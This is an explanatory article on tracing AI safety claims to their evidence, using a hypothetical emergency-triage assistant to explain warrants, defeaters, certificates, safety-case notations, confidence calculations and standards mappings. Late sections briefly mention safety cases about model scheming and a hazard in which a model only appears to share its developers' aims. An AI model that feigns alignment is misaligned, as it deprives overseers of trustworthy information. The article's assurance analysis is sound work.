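# Tracing AI safety claims back to their evidence and standards

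## What it means to trace a safety claim

A safety claim states that, in a specified context, a system is safe or has a property on which its safety depends. AI developers make such claims in the reports they publish with new models, vendors in brochures and tenders, and auditors in their findings. Few readers can test the system themselves, so they depend on the sources cited for the claim, such as a test report, a clause of a standard or a certificate on the vendor's website. Tracing a safety claim means finding the cited source and judging whether it gives a reason to believe the claim.

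In a hypothetical case, a hospital wants to buy a triage assistant, a program that reads the nurse's notes and vital signs for each patient arriving at the emergency department and sorts patients into those who need a doctor at once and those who can wait. According to the vendor's brochure, the assistant misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies. A miss is a patient who needed a doctor at once but whom the assistant classified as able to wait.

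### Claims, evidence and warrants

The brochure's sentence is the claim, but it doesn't specify a version of the assistant or a group of patients. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act in the physical world, says the main claim about a system should identify the versions of the system and its model, the tasks, the operating conditions and the criteria for acceptable risk. A fuller claim would be that version 2 of the assistant, used on adults in city emergency departments, misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies.

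Evidence is a test result, analysis, record or observation that someone offers as a reason to believe a claim. The vendor might run the assistant on the records of past patients and count the misses.

A warrant is the reasoning that explains why the evidence supports the claim. *Annexe 5*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, calls this reasoning the "argument" and illustrates it with a claim that a system is sufficiently robust. The argument is that the developers trained the system on deliberately disturbed inputs to imitate harsh real conditions, and the evidence is whatever shows that they did so. For the triage assistant, the warrant is that future patients will resemble past ones, that the records correctly show who was an emergency, and that there are enough records to reveal a rate as low as 1 in 1,000. Vendors seldom write this reasoning down. A defeater is a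 reason to doubt the claim, the evidence or the step between them, for instance that the hospital treats many children and the test records contained none.

### Standards, controls, audits and certificates

A standard is a published document that sets out agreed requirements or guidance. For example, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system. Such a system consists of the policies, roles and processes through which an organisation runs its AI work.

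A control is a measure an organisation takes to reduce a risk, such as a rule that a nurse rechecks, within half an hour, every patient the assistant has told to wait. A control catalogue is an organised list of controls, from which an organisation picks the ones that fit its risks. One entry might read "test the system before use under realistic conditions".

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines an audit as gathering information about something and judging objectively how far it meets requirements set beforehand. An auditor might sample the vendor's files to check whether its engineers test every release, as the company's own rules require. The standard also classifies such work by who does it. The work is first-party when the provider does it, even through a consultant it hires and controls; second-party when someone with a user's interest does it, such as the hospital as buyer;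 and third-party when the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

ISO's *conformity assessment* page describes certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but doesn't issue certificates, so a company that calls itself "ISO certified" holds a certificate from another organization. A reader needs to know which organization issued it and what it covers.

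ISO/IEC also distinguish verification from validation, and the difference matters for the triage claim. Verification confirms that a statement about past events is true, while validation confirms that a statement about a future use is plausible. An auditor can verify that the assistant missed none of a given set of past emergencies, but validation can show at most that it will plausibly miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 at this hospital next year.

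### Support and correspondence

A trace link is a recorded connection from a claim to the source it relies on, which a reader can follow and check. The link may record support, meaning that the source, if sound, gives reason to believe the claim. It may instead record correspondence, meaning that the two texts deal with the same matter, which by itself gives no reason to believe the claim.

A simple way to check whether a source supports a claim is to suppose the claim is false and ask whether the source would look any different. If the assistant missed 1 emergency in 50, a test on 4,000 emergencies would turn up about 80 misses, so the test result depends on how often the assistant misses emergencies. The catalogue entry about testing under realistic conditions would read the same even if the assistant missed half of all heart attacks. A finding supports a claim when the finding is more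 likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A matching clause number is equally likely either way, so it should not change a careful reader's confidence in the claim.

Correspondence helps an auditor find the right document and spot requirements that nobody has addressed. Crosswalks, the tables that pair items of one standard with items of another, record only correspondence. Meeting a standard can also have legal consequences. Under the EU's presumption of conformity, meeting a harmonised standard counts as meeting the legal requirements it covers until someone shows otherwise. But a footnote to a test report looks the same as a footnote to a clause, so a hurried reader will give them the same credit.

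### Three links for the triage claim

Suppose the brochure attaches three references to its sentence.

One leads to a test report. The vendor ran version 2 on the records of 4,000 past emergencies, and it missed none. If the true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of no misses in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.001 and n at 4,000, this is about 0.018, so an assistant that only just failed to meet the claim would produce a clean result less than once in fifty tries. About 3,000 emergencies without a miss would have been enough to meet the customary 5 per cent threshold. If the report is sound, it strongly supports the claim, but only for version 2 and for patients like those in the records.

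Another reference leads to the catalogue entry on testing under realistic conditions. If this link is sound, it establishes only correspondence, meaning that the catalogue has such an entry and the claim falls under its subject. If the vendor added a record showing that its engineers carried out the control, the reader would know that they tested the assistant but not how well it performed. Evidence that nurses re-check waiting patients would be more useful to the hospital, since a second look limits the harm from a miss, but it wouldn't show how often the assistant misses.

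The last reference leads to a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate covers the vendor's management system, not the assistant. ISO and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), an association of the bodies that accredit certifiers, described the same limit for the older quality standard ISO 9001. According to their *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a certificate should give confidence that an organisation can consistently supply products that meet requirements, but it does not imply that the product itself is certified or superior. A general document on management systems has since replaced that text, as announced in IAF's *expected outcomes of management systems certification* (2019). The limit also applies to certificates for safety management. According to IAF and ISO's *expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000*, on food safety management,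 certified producers may still have to recall food, and the certificate does not confirm full compliance with the law.

The certificate gives some indirect support, because a vendor with working procedures is more likely to have tested properly and to have noticed a bad result. The strength of that support depends partly on the certifier. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. But the certificate doesn't establish the miss rate, which could be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100.

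### How a link can fail

A link that looks complete on paper can fail in five ways.

- The source does not exist. The brochure cites "Clinical Validation Report 7", and the vendor never wrote one.

- The source exists but the reader cannot inspect it. The vendor may call the report confidential, sometimes with good reason: the ICO's guidance accepts that commercially sensitive evidence may sit in a repository open only to a limited group of overseers and auditors. For them the link works. Everybody else has to take someone's word.

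- The source contains something other than what the claim attributes to it. Imagine that the report gives one missed emergency per 1,000 *patients*, and that the brochure turned this into 1 per 1,000 *emergencies*. If one patient in twenty is an emergency, 1,000 patients include 50 emergencies, and the true miss rate is 1 in 50.

- The source concerns another system or another version. The vendor tested version 1 and sells version 2. Certificates invite the same slip. Amazon's cloud business holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for a listed set of services, and AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* warn customers that they are not certified by association. A triage vendor that runs its software on Amazon's servers cannot borrow the certificate.

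- The source is accurate but too weak. Say the test covered 400 emergencies and the assistant missed none. An assistant with a true miss rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass that test 67 per cent of the time, and one with a rate five times as high would still pass it 13 per cent of the time. The report is honest, and it barely separates a good assistant from a poor one.

Misattribution is common even among careful writers. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 references in medical writing against their sources. It estimated that 16.9 per cent of references were faulty. In 8.0 per cent the error was major, which usually meant that the source did not support the statement at all. One of the milder errors changed "42 abscesses in 40 patients" to "42 patients". Rates varied widely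 between studies, and the review found no improvement since the 1980s. These figures come from medical publishing, mostly from peer-reviewed research articles, so they are not an estimate for AI safety documents, but they do show that review before publication misses many faulty references.

Claims that go beyond their evidence are also a familiar problem in AI. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief, describes companies that test models on narrow tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then announce broad abilities such as "reasoning". The brief recommends asking what the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. It deals mainly with claims about capability, but the method is also meant for claims about risk.

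Some of the failures are harder to catch than others. A clerk can find out in an afternoon that a report is missing or that its version number is wrong. Someone needs to know some statistics to see that 400 cases are too few, and needs to know emergency medicine to see that the records are from the wrong patients.

### Traceability and truth

A claim can pass every one of these checks and still be false. Suppose the report is public, the brochure quotes it correctly, the version matches and the sample is large, but the test records count only the emergencies that doctors recognised. Patients whom the staff sent home, and who died there, appear in the data as patients who could wait. If the assistant overlooks the same people, it will score no misses even though its real miss rate is far above 1 in 1,000.

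The science of measurement makes this distinction formally. JCGM's *metrological traceability*, an entry in the international vocabulary of measurement, defines a result as traceable when a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations relates it to a reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty. A note to the entry adds that traceability does not ensure that the uncertainty is small enough for a given purpose or that there are no mistakes. For example, a hospital scale's readings may be traceable to the kilogram but still too imprecise for weighing a newborn.

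A claim can also be true but untraceable. If the vendor lost its test files in a server failure, the assistant would work as well as before and the claim might well be true, but the hospital could not tell from the vendor's papers. A trace link lets readers find and correct errors in a claim. A doctor who reads how the records define an emergency can spot the missing deaths, but could not do so from an assurance alone.

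### Where the practice came from

Tracing began in software engineering as a way to check that large projects followed their plans. *Software and Systems Traceability* (Cleland-Huang, Gotel and Zisman, 2012) dates the idea to a 1968 NATO conference, where a working paper praised three projects for building explicit traces of the design process into their systems. By the 1980s, many national and international standards required traceability, including the American military standard DOD-STD-2167A.

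Gotel and Finkelstein (1994), in *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem*, gave the usual definition of requirements traceability as the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement forwards and backwards, from its origins to its use. Their studies with more than 100 practitioners showed that most of the problems concerned the part of a requirement's life before it was written into a specification. Engineers could follow a requirement into the code but could not find out why it was there. The triage claim has the same gap. A test report may show that the assistant meets the figure of 1 in 1,000, but readers can't tell from the brochure who judged that figure safe enough or on what grounds. Gotel and Finkelstein also warned that documenting information does not guarantee that it can be traced or that it is up to date.

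Industries in which failures can kill people require this kind of tracing. The aviation guideline DO-178B requires links from requirements to design, source code and executable code, with demands that depend on how critical the requirement is. NASA requires its project managers to link software requirements, in both directions, to hazards, design components and test procedures, depending on the class of software. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Software and Systems Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, the record of a 2015 research seminar, gives two reasons for such rules. Links show directly that engineers have dealt with particular hazards, and they are an indirect sign of orderly work.

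Practice fell well short of the rules. In *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, Mäder, Jones and colleagues (2013) examined ten submissions that manufacturers had prepared for the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical devices. They concluded that the traceability information regulators receive is often weak enough to cast doubt on a product rather than create confidence in it. The Dagstuhl organisers report that almost all the submissions in such an analysis had serious deficiencies, including missing paths and missing or redundant links, and that reviewers struggled to understand why individual links were there. A later analysis of seven projects from the car, aviation, medical and space industries found similar problems.

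The same industries developed the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Developers and researchers have since applied it to AI, where it fits less well. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that safety cases developed around deterministic systems that engineers build to a specification. There, an engineer can link the requirement "sound the alarm when the pressure passes this limit" to the lines of code that implement it. If the triage assistant is a trained model, no line of its code contains the rule for recognising a heart attack. An engineer can link that requirement only to tests of the finished model, so the safety claim depends much more on the warrant.

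## How a safety case connects a claim to evidence

A safety case explains in writing why the evidence supports a claim, an explanation that a brochure leaves out. Its author splits a claim about the system into narrower claims until a test or a record can support each one directly. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the UK nuclear industry adopted the practice in 1965, after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. Regulators set the goals and left operators to show how they had met them, because fixed rules tended to lag behind the technology.

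### Toulmin's model of argument

The basic pattern comes from the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided everyday arguments into six parts in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). The argument for the triage assistant has all six. The claim is that the assistant misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies, and the data are the results of a test in which it missed none. The warrant is that an assistant with no misses in several thousand past emergencies will miss very few future ones. The backing is the justification for the warrant, in this case statistics and knowledge of who comes to emergency departments. The qualifier is a phrase such as "very probably" that shows how firmly the claim follows. The rebuttal is an exception, such as "unless the hospital treats many children".

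Toulmin's scheme helps a reviewer find the parts of an argument that its author left out, but it has no procedure for working out how strong the whole argument is. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) trace most writing on assurance arguments to Toulmin and the study of informal argument. They note that this tradition does not generally treat an argument's strength as something to measure.

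### Two ways to draw an argument

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), one of the two dominant notations, a rectangle holds a claim, called a "goal". A parallelogram holds a "strategy", which explains how a goal is split into smaller ones, and a circle holds a "solution", which points to a piece of evidence. Side boxes record context, assumptions and justifications. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) describes refining the top goal into more and more detailed goals until one links directly to evidence. GSN is common in defence. According to figures cited in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN by 2014.

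The other notation, claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), has three main parts, and its "argument" serves the purpose of both Toulmin's warrant and GSN's strategy. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) explains that the tree is needed because a claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for any evidence to support or refute directly. It treats a claim asserted without justification as an assumption, which a reviewer can then list and question.

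CAE also has a small set of standard steps. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, count five:

- Concretion makes a vague claim precise, for instance by turning "acceptably safe" into a miss rate.
- Decomposition splits a claim into parts.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, such as the version the vendor tested and the version it sells.
- Calculation derives one quantity from others.
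- Evidence incorporation attaches a document or a result to the claim it supports.

An author who has to name the step will find it harder to slide from one claim to a different one.

### A safety case for the triage assistant

The top claim is that version 2 of the assistant is acceptably safe for sorting adults in the hospital's emergency department. The context records what counts as an emergency and how nurses use the assistant, including that they recheck waiting patients within half an hour.

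"Acceptably safe" must be defined concretely. Suppose the hospital decides it means that the assistant misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies and that the recheck catches most misses before the patient comes to harm. These two conditions are enough only if the assistant has no other serious hazards. It might also crash on a busy night, or raise so many false alarms that doctors reach the real emergencies late. The safety case therefore needs a further claim, that misses are the only serious hazard, supported by a hazard analysis.

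The claim about the miss rate rests on four sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| For patients like those in the test records, version 2 misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies | A log of the test: 3,000 emergencies, no misses | Engineers trained the assistant on some of the same records |
| The records correctly show who was an emergency | Two doctors reread a sample of the files | The files leave out deaths after the patient went home |
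| The test patients resemble the hospital's patients | A comparison of ages, symptoms and outcomes | The records come from hospitals with younger patients |
| The hospital will run the software that the vendor tested | A record identifying the installed version | Another company supplies the underlying model and updates it without notice |

The claim about the miss rate follows if all four are true. If any is false, the argument fails, although the assistant may still be good enough.

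The brochure had evidence only for the first row. If it had been laid out like this, a reader with no medical training could have seen that the other three rows were empty. The notation is useful for finding such gaps. Weaver, Despotou and colleagues recommend it to reviewers in *Combining Software Evidence* as a way to check whether a set of evidence is complete.

A full table can still rest on poor evidence, so someone has to read the underlying files to judge it. One vendor might compare patients across 200,000 visits and another across a single weekend, and their diagrams would be identical. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) makes the general point that GSN shows how an author has structured an argument but gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good or sufficient.

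### What 3,000 clean results establish

The first row uses the formula already applied to the vendor's test report. The 95 per cent upper bound is the miss rate p at which the chance of a clean result is 5 per cent, and at any higher rate the chance is smaller. Solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.000998, or about 1 in 1,000. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer.

Now suppose the assistant misses one. The bound becomes the rate at which one miss *or fewer* would occur 5 per cent of the time:

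(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ + 3000p(1 − p)²⁹⁹⁹ = 0.05

The solution is p ≈ 0.00158, or about 1.6 in 1,000. The assistant missed 1 emergency in 3,000, a third of the rate in the brochure, but the test no longer supports the brochure's claim at this level of confidence. To support it with a single miss, the vendor would have needed about 4,740 emergencies.

A test this strict fails many good products. An assistant that misses 1 in 2,000 emergencies, half the claimed rate, gets through 3,000 without a miss only 22 per cent of the time, so its vendor will be tempted to try again. But if a vendor runs five separate sets of 3,000 and reports only the best, an assistant that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 will produce at least one clean set more than a fifth of the time. Correcting the software after a miss and rerunning the same records is no better, because the engineers have fitted the software to those cases. A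 reviewer should therefore ask for a log of every run.

The 95 per cent figure describes the test, not the probability that the claim is true. To get that probability, an assessor also needs a view, formed before the test, of how likely different miss rates are. An assessor who started by treating every miss rate as equally likely would end up about 95 per cent sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, while one who had seen several similar products fail would be less sure.

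### Whether the test patients resemble real ones

This arithmetic applies only to patients like those in the vendor's records. Some heart attacks cause no chest pain, and an assistant might often overlook them. Suppose that these heart attacks make up 2 per cent of the emergencies in the records (60 of 3,000) but 10 per cent of those at the hospital. Suppose also that the assistant misses 3 per cent of these heart attacks and no other emergencies.

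At the hospital, the assistant will miss 3 in every 1,000 emergencies, three times the claimed rate. But it has a 16 per cent chance of completing the vendor's test without a miss, because 0.97⁶⁰ ≈ 0.16. If the records had matched the hospital's cases, they would have included 300 quiet emergencies, and the assistant's chance of passing would have been about 1 in 9,000.

The test log can't reveal this problem because it would be the same whichever hospital the vendor sold to. Adding more records from the same source would eventually expose the misses, but the measured rate would settle at 0.6 in 1,000, which is below the claimed limit. The third row of the table is a separate claim and needs its own evidence. The vendor could compare the two groups of patients, though only on recorded features. It would be better for the hospital to run the assistant alongside its nurses for some months,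 with nobody acting on the output, and then check what it would have missed.

### How doubt accumulates

An assessor has studied all four rows and is 95 per cent sure of each. How sure should they be that the argument holds?

Confidence in the overall claim depends on how the doubts about its four sub-claims overlap. Each sub-claim has a 5 per cent chance of being false. If no two are ever false together, the chances add up to 20 per cent, which leaves 80 per cent confidence in the overall claim. If all four are always false together, the confidence is 95 per cent. If they are independent, it is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. Real cases can fall anywhere in this range. For example, a vendor that took all its records from one badly run hospital might have both wrong labels and unusual patients, so the two sub-claims about labels and patients would tend to be false together.

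These figures give the probability that all four sub-claims are true. The miss rate could be below 1 in 1,000 even if one of them is false, so the claim itself may be somewhat more probable, but the argument gives no reason to think so.

A safety case with only four premises is very small. If a case has twenty necessary and independent premises, each 95 per cent probable, the probability that all of them are true is 36 per cent. Without assuming independence, the lower bound is zero. To be 95 per cent sure of an argument with four independent premises, an assessor would have to be about 98.7 per cent sure of each. It is hard to say what evidence would raise an honest assessor's confidence that two groups of patients are alike from 95 to 98.7 per cent.

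### Attempts to calculate confidence

Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed ways to turn judgements about individual pieces of evidence into one figure for the top claim. Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve such techniques. Five use Bayesian belief networks, diagrams in which the probability of each node depends on the nodes that feed into it. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which distinguish disbelief in a claim from ignorance about it. One uses weighted averages.

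For each technique, they tried to reproduce its inventors' published worked example and then change it so that the answer became absurd. They succeeded with nine. Two of the other three had no example they could replicate, and the third had an example that was a poor basis for variations.

One of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples concerns a system with 21 hazards and evidence that engineers have dealt with each. The technique gave a sufficiency score of 0.801 to the claim that all the hazards were under control. They then replaced the evidence for one hazard with evidence that was almost worthless. The good evidence about the other twenty masked the bad evidence, so the score fell only to 0.765, which still counted as acceptable. When they next relabelled nineteen of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, the score dropped to 0.079, even though the system and the evidence stayed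 the same.

Another technique computed confidence that a system was safe partly from confidence that its list of hazards was complete. Reducing confidence in the list from 85 per cent to 0.1 per cent lowered the computed confidence in safety only from 89.5 per cent to 86.4 per cent. A person who thought the list was almost certainly incomplete would not be that sure the system was safe.

A counterexample shows that a technique can fail, but not how often. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect technique might still do better than unaided judgement on average, but say its proponents would have to show this with experiments or historical records. They found little of either. One team calibrated its formulas on data from 31 master's students and then apparently tested the formulas on the same data. Another gave a presentation to 21 safety experts and asked for their opinions. Graydon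 and Holloway concluded that nobody should yet rely on such a technique when deciding whether to put a critical system into service.

They also doubted that anyone could apply these methods to a full-sized argument. Diemert and Weber (2026) have since estimated the time required in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*. For an argument with about 350 nodes, close to the average of six published cases, their model predicts 13 to 26 hours, depending on the method. That is manageable, but they didn't time anyone doing the work. They assumed five minutes to assess each piece of evidence and thirty seconds for each decision about how belief passes up the tree. Five minutes is enough to check that someone signed a test report, but not to find out whether 3,000 patient records have the right labels.

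### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby instead start by asking which doubts remain and whether anyone has dealt with them. They worry about confirmation bias, since the people who write a safety case are trying to show that the system is safe. Their method makes those people argue against their own case in several ways.

Bloomfield and Rushby want each step of reasoning to be deductive, so that the sub-claims, if true, guarantee the claim above them. This usually requires a *side claim* that states the condition for the step to work. In the triage case, one side claim is that misses are the only serious hazard. If an author can't yet support a side claim, they suggest leaving it in the diagram without evidence as a reminder of the gap.

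They also want authors to weigh each piece of evidence by how much more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false. An assistant that misses 1 in 2,000 emergencies passes the triage test 22 per cent of the time, while one that misses 1 in 500 passes 0.25 per cent of the time. A pass is about ninety times as likely with the better assistant, so it is strong evidence for telling the two apart. In Bloomfield and Rushby's own example, engineers have checked a tool that marks test results as right or wrong, but only on the previous version of the system, and the requirements have changed slightly since then. However thorough that check was, it provides no evidence that the tool marks results correctly under the changed requirements.

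For most cases they recommend rough grades such as "high" and "low" over exact numbers. Six outside reviewers applied Assurance 2.0 to a published safety case from Google DeepMind, and two of them weighed the evidence in this way. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the exercise made them examine the evidence from several angles, but that its results were not directly useful.

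The main activity is searching for defeaters, or reasons for doubt. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes the three kinds used in *eliminative argumentation*, a method that builds confidence by removing doubts one at a time. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a report that the triage assistant sent home a patient with a stroke. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a gap in the test log. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is accurate. For example, the patients in the test log may have been too young. Bloomfield and Rushby use only two kinds and count weak or irrelevant evidence as undercutting. They also recommend writing a *counter-case*, a complete safety case for the opposite conclusion.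 For the triage assistant, someone would try to prove that it is dangerous and see how strong a case they could make.

The authors must refute each defeater, change the system or the case to address it, or accept it as a residual doubt and explain why the risk is tolerable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) concludes that a safety case is incomplete and its top claim unsupported until its authors have dismissed or accepted every potential defeater. Authors could satisfy that rule by dismissing defeaters too easily, so the reasons for each dismissal matter. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, with the rationale for raising or dismissing it, the assumptions behind that judgement and the possible impact. Reviewers can then check the dismissals as well as the claims.

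Bloomfield and Rushby call a case *indefeasible* when no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. No search can establish that completely, because a team can't list doubts that never occurred to it. For example, a team of engineers with no emergency doctor would probably not think of heart attacks without chest pain.

In their later report, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) allow confidence to be calculated only after reviewers have found the argument logically sound and resolved its defeaters. They used to recommend multiplying confidences or adding up doubts, as in the triage example. They now restrict both rules to special cases, because in a tall tree the figure for the top claim always comes out very low, almost regardless of the argument's content.

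In their view, the right rule depends on why a claim has several sub-claims. Sometimes two lines of evidence independently remove doubts about the same thing. In their example, tests make assessors 95 per cent confident that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code makes them 90 per cent confident. The remaining doubts of 5 and 10 per cent multiply to 0.5 per cent, so confidence rises to 99.5 per cent. But if the assessors are only 90 per cent sure that the two methods are independent and sufficient, the result is about 89.5 per cent, which is lower than the confidence from the tests alone.

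In other arguments, every step has to hold. Bloomfield and Rushby take an example from Barrett and colleagues, in which an AI developer promises to take a dangerous function out of service within a week. The developer must detect new cyberattacks, update the safety case, and then switch the system off. Assessors were 48, 81 and 56 per cent confident in these steps. Multiplying the figures gives about 22 per cent confidence overall, while adding up the doubts gives zero confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby regard 22 per cent as exactly right, because each figure already assumes that the earlier steps worked. The triage case is also of this type, because it needs all four of its sub-claims.

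Bloomfield and Rushby also answer the NASA study. They say a case with one nearly worthless piece of evidence among twenty would never reach the calculation, because reviewers would already have rejected it as unsound. Their rule also multiplies by confidence in the hazard list, so a worthless list leaves almost no confidence in the system. This deals with the counterexamples, but it leaves the hardest decisions to the reviewers who judge soundness first. The two sides still disagree about averaging. Averaging a sub-claim at 95 per cent confidence with another at 50 gives 72.5 per cent, but splitting the stronger one into ten parts, each still at 95, raises the average to 90.9. Graydon and Holloway regard this as a flaw. Bloomfield and Rushby call it contrived, since confidence in each of ten small tests should be lower than in one large one. That holds if assessors adjust the figures properly.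 Graydon and Holloway had asked for trials to show whether they do, but Bloomfield and Rushby reply only with reasoning and worked examples.

### Templates and whole-system arguments for AI

Several groups have adapted these ideas to AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* classifies the parts of an AI safety case and offers templates for combining them. For example, it distinguishes claims about what a system can do from claims about the constraints on it, and arguments that demonstrate a property from arguments that compare the system with something else. Its seven families of evidence include test results, expert judgement, field data and studies of a model's inner mechanisms. The categories may overlap.

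It also describes four reusable patterns for problems common in AI. One covers systems without a reliable set of right answers, where the developer argues that the system is no worse than what it replaces. The paper applies its approach to a government system for evaluating tenders. A triage vendor might claim that the assistant misses no more emergencies than nurses do. That would be easier to test than a rate of 1 in 1,000, but it is a weaker claim than it sounds if nobody has measured how many emergencies nurses miss. Another pattern covers models that change after release, the defeater in the last row of the triage table.

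Habli and colleagues, mostly at the University of York, focus more on what surrounds the model. Their BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) has four linked parts. An ethics argument weighs safety against other values, such as fairness and human autonomy. A system argument covers the setting in which people use the model, including backups, monitoring and human oversight. The other two arguments cover the model itself, one for single-purpose models and one for general-purpose models. Habli and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model can't cause harm on its own, because harm also requires a setting and people who act on the output. For the triage assistant, the system argument would cover the half-hourly recheck and the chance that nurses come to trust the assistant and recheck less carefully, both of which a safety case about the model alone would leave out.

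### The dispute over frontier AI safety cases

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier AI, have also taken up safety cases. The influential early paper *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components of a safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope within which the case is valid. In many of these cases, developers argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability.

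Feakins and colleagues, including Habli, who also co-wrote the BIG argument, object that this work borrows the name of the safety case and leaves out much of the method. Their main complaint is that frontier AI cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model, whereas in established practice engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Frontier AI cases also rely on tests that found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to use because of choices its engineers made throughout its development, and tests are one step among many. Feakins and colleagues also find mistakes in the arguments. One template goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without the reasoning needed to connect them, which Toulmin calls the warrant.

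Supporters of frontier AI safety cases cite the record of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation. That record is a reason to expect the same results only if AI developers adopt the techniques those industries used.

The frontier AI literature already accepts part of this criticism. *Safety cases for frontier AI* notes that in some contexts developers produce the case before they build the system and keep updating it, and it reports the criticism that safety cases can give a false sense of assurance. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge such passages but find them too brief. A stronger defence is that developers discover what a large model can do only after they have trained it, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out, so records of careful design choices provide less evidence about a model than about an engine. Feakins and colleagues also expect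 many of the older quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI. But this defence doesn't justify leaving out the warrant or what developers do know about training.

Their own example illustrates a better structure. The top goal is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two hazardous events: the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it only appears to share its developers' aims. Each branch covers controls during development, at release and afterwards. One control is to filter weapons material out of the training data, and the evidence given is that filtering reduced harmful outputs by "X%". Most of the other results are also placeholders, which is reasonable in an illustration. But the structure includes no threshold for a sufficient reduction, so a developer could replace the X with 5 or 95 without changing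 the boxes or arrows.

### Scoring claims and evidence separately

A method from the self-driving car industry deals with that problem more directly. *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) describes how to go through a case from the bottom up and score the support for each claim. The paper comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and the engineering association SAE International published it in April 2026.

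Assessors rate each claim in two domains. Procedural support concerns whether the company has properly specified a process, and implementation support concerns whether it can show that it applied the process. Assessors rate the status of each piece of evidence independently of both. For the claim that nurses recheck waiting patients within half an hour, a written hospital rule would be procedural support, and time-stamped entries in the patient files would be implementation support. A hospital with an excellent rule and no entries would score well on procedural support and badly on implementation support, a difference that a single combined score might hide.

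Both domains concern processes, so high scores would not show whether a recheck after half an hour is soon enough to save a patient with a heart attack. Schnelle and colleagues describe their scoring as a starting point that is not conclusive on its own. They intend the results mainly to help a company decide internally what to improve.

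## What a mapping between two standards can carry

Suppose the triage vendor already meets a standard for hospital software, and a hospital asks whether the assistant also meets an AI standard with 40 requirements. The vendor replies with a crosswalk, a table that matches 20 of the 40 requirements to requirements in the software standard. Unlike a safety case, a crosswalk lists only requirements and contains no evidence about the assistant, so what the hospital can learn from it depends on how the matched requirements relate.

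### Four styles of mapping

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes frameworks and control catalogues for security and privacy, and other organisations map their own documents to them. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) set out NIST's method for making these mappings in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*. They observe that many existing mappings don't record how the paired items are related. In their example, a mapping links a standard's "Identity Governance" control to NIST's control on account management. A reader can't tell whether the two are equivalent, whether one is part of the other or a prerequisite for it, or whether they merely overlap. Such a mapping saves readers a little time by pointing them to a relevant passage, but they still have to read both documents.

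Scarfone and colleagues describe four styles of mapping:

- A concept crosswalk records only that two items are related.
- A supportive mapping records how one item helps to achieve another. "A supports B" means that applying A, alone or with other measures, achieves B in whole or in part. The mapper can add that A is one example of how to achieve B, that A is integral to B, or that A has to come first. Other labels mark identical wording, equivalent meaning and contradiction.
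- A set theory mapping treats each item as a set of contents and records how the two sets compare.
- A structural mapping records the hierarchy inside a document, such as which controls belong to which family.

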